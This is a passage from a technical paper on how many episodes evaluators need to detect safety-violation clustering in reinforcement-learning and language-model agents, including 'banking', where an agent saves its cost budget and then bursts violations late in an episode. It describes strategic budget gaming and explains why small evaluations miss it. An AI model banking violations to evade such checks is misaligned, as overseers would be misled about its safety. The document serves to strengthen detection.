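for 80% power in a one-sided test. With the earlier example's β of 0.1 and an s of 2.5, as halfway through RANDOM, the evaluator needs about 99 burst starts. If s is 5, about 25 are enough. If s is 10, the formula gives about six, although it is only a rough guide for such small numbers.

An evaluator can therefore use many fewer episodes by making slack vary more, for example by forcing early violations in half of them. If slack hardly varies, even a large collection of recordings may be of little use.

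Changing the budget shown to the agent can be even more efficient. Suppose an evaluator makes eight copies of an episode at step 800, tells four that they have 25 units left and tells the other four that they have 5. If all four in the first group burst and none in the second do, the probability of getting that split by chance is 1 in 70.

Detecting a weaker response takes far more copies. If 20% of the copies burst with the larger allowance and 5% with the smaller one, the evaluator needs about 75 per group, and a placebo group would add another 75. These copies all start from the same saved state, so they only show what the agent does in that situation. Spreading them over many saved states takes little extra effort and gives a more general answer.

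### Agents that rarely violate

Many agents commit only a few violations per episode, but evaluators can still detect clustering by counting the episodes in which violations fall close together.

Suppose every episode of 1,000 steps has exactly two violations. Under random placement, they fall within 10 steps of each other (a close pair) in 2% of episodes. If an agent produces close pairs in 20% of its episodes, the evaluator needs 14 episodes to detect the clustering with 80% power. The evaluator rejects random placement if at least two of the 14 contain a close pair, which gives a false alarm rate of about 3%. If the agent produces close pairs in only 5% of its episodes, the evaluator needs roughly 200 episodes for the same power.

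Episodes with fewer than two violations add nothing to this test, because they contain no gap between violations. If an agent averages half a violation per episode and its violations are independent, only 9% of episodes have two or more. The evaluator would have to run about 155 episodes to get 14 usable ones.

The bank tests have the same limitation. When Berkowitz and colleagues simulated 250-day records of accurate 1% VaR forecasts, they could compute the Weibull gap test in only 69% of the records and the regression test in 92%. These shares are close to the probabilities that a record contains at least two violations (71%) and at least one (92%). They left out the other records when they measured power, so their figures for 250 days make the tests look somewhat more useful than they are in practice.

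### Rare banking

An agent might bank its budget in only 1% of episodes. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, an evaluator needs n episodes such that

1 − 0.99ⁿ ≥ 0.95

The smallest such n is 299. If no episode shows banking, the same formula gives the highest plausible rate, which is roughly 3 divided by the number of episodes.

| Episodes | Chance of seeing at least one case if 1% contain banking | Highest plausible rate if none is seen |
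|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 25.9% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 3.0% |
| 128 | 72.4% | 2.3% |
| 299 | 95.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 0.3% |

The sign test for late bursts needs at least five bursts, so it also takes many more episodes than observing a single case of banking. If 1% of episodes contain a case and each case produces one burst, the evaluator needs about 915 episodes for a 95% chance of collecting five bursts.

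An evaluation may need fewer episodes if it uses situations designed to encourage banking, with plenty of unspent budget and a tempting forbidden shortcut. If the agent banks in 20% of these episodes, running 14 gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. One case would show that the agent can bank its budget, but the 20% wouldn't be an estimate of how often it does so in ordinary use.

### Violations are the sample

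A published simulation shows how little the number of steps can matter. Alswaidan, Jin and Varner (2026), in *Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns*, measured the power of Christoffersen's joint test, a version of the Markov test that also checks the frequency of violations. Every simulated record had 572 days, with about 6 expected violations for 1% VaR forecasts and about 29 for 5% forecasts.

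They varied the dependence between days, which is the chance of a violation after a day with a violation minus the chance after a clean day. For example, at a dependence of 0.20 and an overall rate of 5%, the chance is 24% after a day with a violation and 4% after a clean day.

| Dependence | Rejected, about 6 violations | Rejected, about 29 violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 3.2% | 4.1% |
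| 0.05 | 11.4% | 15.3% |
| 0.10 | 22.1% | 39.0% |
| 0.20 | 42.6% | 83.9% |
| 0.30 | 62.8% | 97.9% |
| 0.50 | 81.5% | 100% |

At a dependence of 0.20, power nearly doubled when there were more violations in records of the same length. Kupiec's count test rejected 9.4% of records in both cases.

Dependence in agents is sometimes much stronger than this. It is about 0.80 in HAZARD VISITS, and it was 0.37 for the errors of software-engineering agents described earlier and 0.53 for those of computer-use agents. If safety violations clustered as strongly as these errors, six violations in one record of this length might well be enough to detect the clustering. But those error rates pool easy and hard tasks, so the dependence within a single run may be weaker.

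With few violations, passing the joint test is poor evidence that a forecast is sound. One of the models that Alswaidan and colleagues tested on real market data had nine violations of its 1% VaR. It passed the joint test with a p-value of 0.14, but a regression test rejected it with a p-value of 0.02. Alswaidan and colleagues therefore describe the results at the 1% level as limited by statistical power and don't treat them as clear passes.

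Detection improves slowly as records get longer. In Berkowitz and colleagues' simulations, with a false alarm rate of 10%, the regression test detected bad 1% VaR forecasts in 33% to 47% of 250-day records, depending on the trading desk. With 1,500 days and about 15 expected violations, it detected them in 62% to 74% of records. For 5% forecasts over the same 1,500 days, the range was 71% to 85%.

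More data does not help if the test is designed to detect a different pattern from the one in the data. On the desk whose violations hardly clustered, the gap test, with gaps measured in whole days, rejected 14% of the 250-day records and 4% of the 1,500-day records. More episodes may also not help an evaluator who runs a clustering test on an agent that spreads its banked violations over the second half of each episode.

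An evaluation of language-model agents may need many runs to collect enough violations. At the rate found in the safety audit mentioned earlier, collecting 29 unsafe actions would take about 1,120 runs, and most runs would contain at most one.

### The sampling error of CVaR and maxima

CVaR needs more data than an average because only the worst cases determine it. With 100 episodes, the CVaR of the worst 10% is the average of just ten totals. Suppose total cost per episode follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10, so that the true CVaR is 33. After 100 episodes, the standard error is 1.0 for the mean and about 4.4 for the CVaR. Reducing the CVaR's standard error to 1.0 would take about 1,900 episodes. For the worst 1%, the estimate from 100 episodes is the total of a single episode, and its standard error is about 13.

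The error can be worse when high costs are rare. Tetteh and Fleming's example policy, which incurs all its cost in one episode out of ten, has a CVaR of 100 at the 10% level. An evaluation of ten episodes has a 35% chance of including no episodes with any cost, in which case the estimated CVaR is 0.

*On E-Backtesting* (Oestmann and Dickhaus, 2026) studies how many observations it takes to detect that a forecast of expected shortfall (the usual name for CVaR in bank regulation) is too low. Its method updates the evidence after every observation and raises an alarm once the evidence passes a threshold. A threshold of 20 keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5%, no matter how often the tester checks. This would suit expensive agent evaluations, because the evaluator could run episodes one at a time and stop early.

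In one set of simulations, the forecaster got the 99% VaR right but underestimated how far losses exceed it on average. When losses had an exponential tail and the forecast of this excess was a fifth of the true value, reaching 80% power took 2,050 observations. When the forecast was half the true value, even 6,000 observations, the most simulated, were too few. Only losses above the VaR affect the evidence, so 2,050 observations contain about 20 useful ones. At the 99.9% level, 6,000 observations contain six useful ones on average, and even a forecast of a tenth of the true excess usually went undetected.

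Far fewer observations were needed when the forecaster also underestimated the VaR, because more losses then exceeded it. With both forecasts at half their true values, 80% power took 997 observations at the 99% level. But Oestmann and Dickhaus found it very hard to detect a forecaster who ignored how one day's loss depends on the previous day's, probably because the average forecast remained about right.

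When CVaR is computed over step costs, the worst 1% of a 1,000-step episode is ten steps, and all ten may belong to one burst. An evaluator should then count them as one piece of evidence about how the agent behaves rather than ten separate ones.

The maximum tends to rise as the evaluator collects more data. In a single draw of RANDOM, the maximum cost in any 50 steps is usually 3 to 5. Across 100 draws, the highest value is usually 6 or 7, even though the violations are generated in the same way. Longer episodes also tend to raise the maximum because they contain more windows. If 1% of episodes contain a severe step, its cost will be the maximum in about 10% of evaluations with ten episodes and 63% of those with 100.

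An agent with more test episodes tends to look worse on any maximum pooled across episodes. Evaluators can avoid this by computing the maximum for each episode separately, then reporting the median and a high percentile of those maximums. If episodes differ in length, evaluators still need to compare the results with those from randomly placed violations, or compare stretches of equal length.

### Steps in the same episode are not independent

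An evaluation of 100 episodes with 1,000 steps each has 100,000 steps, but they contain far less information than 100,000 independent ones. Some episodes are harder than others, so a violation at one step makes violations elsewhere in the episode more likely. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between two steps from the same episode. For N episodes of T steps, the equivalent number of independent steps for estimating the violation rate is

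N·T/(1 + (T − 1)·ρ)

If ρ is 0.05, the 100,000 steps are equivalent to about 1,960 independent ones. Doubling episode length raises this only to about 1,980, while doubling the number of episodes raises it to about 3,930. So an evaluator who can run more steps should usually add episodes rather than lengthen them.

Even a small intraclass correlation can greatly reduce the effective sample size. In the earlier example, the agent had violation rates of 4% in hard episodes and 1% in easy ones. If both kinds of episode are equally common, the intraclass correlation is only 0.009, but the 100,000 steps provide about as much information as 9,800 independent steps.

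Ignoring dependence can make a test seem more powerful than it is. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) examines a method that grades experts on questions with known answers. In simulations with 30 questions, an ideal test given the dependence between answers detected a biased expert 53.8% of the time when the answers were independent, but only 26.0% at a dependence of 0.2. The standard score, which ignores dependence, wrongly rejected 27.8% of well-calibrated experts at 0.2, instead of 5%.

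A longer record can make confidence intervals less reliable. *Time-Varying Tails* (2026) tested intervals for estimates of how extreme the largest values in a time series can be. The intervals contained the true value in 52% of simulations with 1,000 observations and 44% with 2,000, far below their nominal level. Most of the shortfall came from a bias caused by dependence. Coverage probably fell with more data because the intervals narrowed while the bias remained.

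An evaluator can estimate a statistic's sampling error by resampling whole episodes. From 100 recorded episodes, the evaluator draws 100 at random with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all, and recomputes the statistic. The evaluator repeats this a thousand times and uses the spread of the results as the estimate. Resampling individual steps instead would break up the bursts the evaluator wants to measure and make the error look too small.

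For Tetteh and Fleming's policy, with 1,000-step episodes and violations that cost 1 each, the standard error of the mean cost over 100 episodes is 3.0, but resampling steps gives an estimate of about 0.3. An evaluator who resampled steps would report a mean of 10 with a 95% interval of about 9.4 to 10.6, when the correct interval is roughly 4 to 16.

Resampling episodes can't reveal behavior that the recordings don't contain. If none of ten episodes contains a violation, no resample will either, and the estimated error will be zero. The evaluator should then report the highest plausible rate of episodes with violations, which is 26% in this case.

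Shuffling steps within an episode tests for clustering. *Volatility in Prediction Markets* (2026) applies the same idea to violations of forecasts in many separate contracts. In one pooled sample, the violation rate was 3.2% after an hour without a violation and 35.3% after an hour with one. Shuffling violations only within each contract removes the effect of different violation rates between contracts, and strong evidence of clustering remained in this sample.

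Episodes may also depend on one another. Berkowitz and colleagues considered combining the records of several trading desks to get more violations, but warned that this required assuming the desks were independent, which was probably unrealistic. Kwon and colleagues tested agents that remember earlier episodes of the same deployment. With their A-Lag method, both the share of episodes over budget and the mean excess fell after the first episode in every environment. An evaluator of such agents should resample whole deployments and analyze first episodes separately from later ones.

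### What raises the number

Another model often labels the violations of language-model agents, and its errors can increase the number of episodes an evaluation needs. If the judge misses 20% of violations at random, it catches both members of a close pair only 64% of the time, so the test for close pairs needs 23 episodes instead of 14. In LATE BURST, the same error rate would reduce the longest run from 25 to about 9 on average, but the maximum cost in 50 steps only from 25 to about 20.

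False positives can distort results more when real violations are rare. If an agent commits two violations in a 1,000-step episode and the judge wrongly flags 1% of clean steps, it adds about ten false violations, so most of the flagged steps would be errors. A judge that misreads the situation might also flag 20 harmless steps in a row, which would look like a burst of violations. If 1% of episodes contain banking and the judge also reports it in 1% of the others, an evaluator should expect about three real cases and three false ones among 299 episodes, so a person needs to check each report.

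**Episodes that end early.** An agent can't produce a burst of violations at step 801 if its episode ends at step 600. If 40% of episodes end before banking would occur, for reasons unrelated to the agent's violations, the evaluator needs 499 episodes instead of 299.

Episodes often end early for reasons related to the violations, which also introduces bias. If the system stops agents that exceed their budget, the episodes that reach step 800 come mostly from agents with budget left. The evaluator should compare violation rates only among episodes still running at a given step, and should measure the time of a burst against the planned length of the episode. If a burst at step 300 causes the system to stop the agent, the recorded episode ends there, and measuring against its recorded length would make the burst look late.

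Trying several statistics makes false alarms more likely, just as trying several window lengths does. Dividing the 5% threshold among seven statistics to correct for this leaves about 0.7% for each test. Two out of two bursts in the last fifth of the episode are then no longer enough, and the evaluator needs four out of four. The sign test needs eight out of eight, and the test for close pairs needs 27 episodes instead of 14. Choosing one main statistic in advance avoids the stricter threshold.

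**Differences between training seeds.** Training the same algorithm with different random seeds can produce policies that behave differently. Anyone making a claim about the training method therefore has to treat each trained policy as one observation. This isn't necessary when the question is whether one finished agent is safe.

Suppose mean episode cost has a standard deviation of 5 across seeds, and individual episode costs have a standard deviation of 10 around each policy's mean. With three seeds and 100 episodes each, the standard error of the overall mean is 2.9. With ten seeds and ten episodes each, it is 1.9, even though there are only a third as many episodes in total.

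The problem is worse when the behavior is rare. If a training method produces a banking policy in one seed out of five, there is a 51% chance that three seeds will produce none. It takes 14 seeds to have a 95% chance of getting at least one, and running more episodes with the first three seeds doesn't improve the odds.

### Current practice in safe reinforcement learning

The evaluations described earlier, such as the 50 episodes in *SB-TRPO* and the 128 in *CRAX*, are small by these standards. They may be enough to estimate mean cost, and they are enough to detect an agent that bursts late in most episodes. But if banking occurred in 1% of episodes, there would be a 60% chance of seeing none in an evaluation of 50 episodes and a 28% chance in one of 128.

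Kwon and colleagues collected more data than this. They trained each model with three seeds and ran 15 deployments on every test task. Each deployment on the running tasks had ten episodes, giving 450 episodes per method and test task. On HalfCheetah, A-Lag exceeded its budget in an average of 15.8% of episodes, or about 71 of every 450. That might be enough for a slack regression to detect a moderate effect, especially since budgets varied at random. However, the 450 episodes came from only 45 deployments and three trained models, so they contain less information than 450 independent episodes.

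Three seeds are too few to support a general claim about the method. A-Lag had a lower mean cost than Safe AD with all three seeds in two of the five environments, and with two of the three seeds in the others. If the methods were equally good, A-Lag would have the lower mean cost with all three seeds 12.5% of the time and with at least two of them half the time. A sign test needs at least five seeds to reach the 5% level, even if A-Lag has the lower mean cost with all of them.
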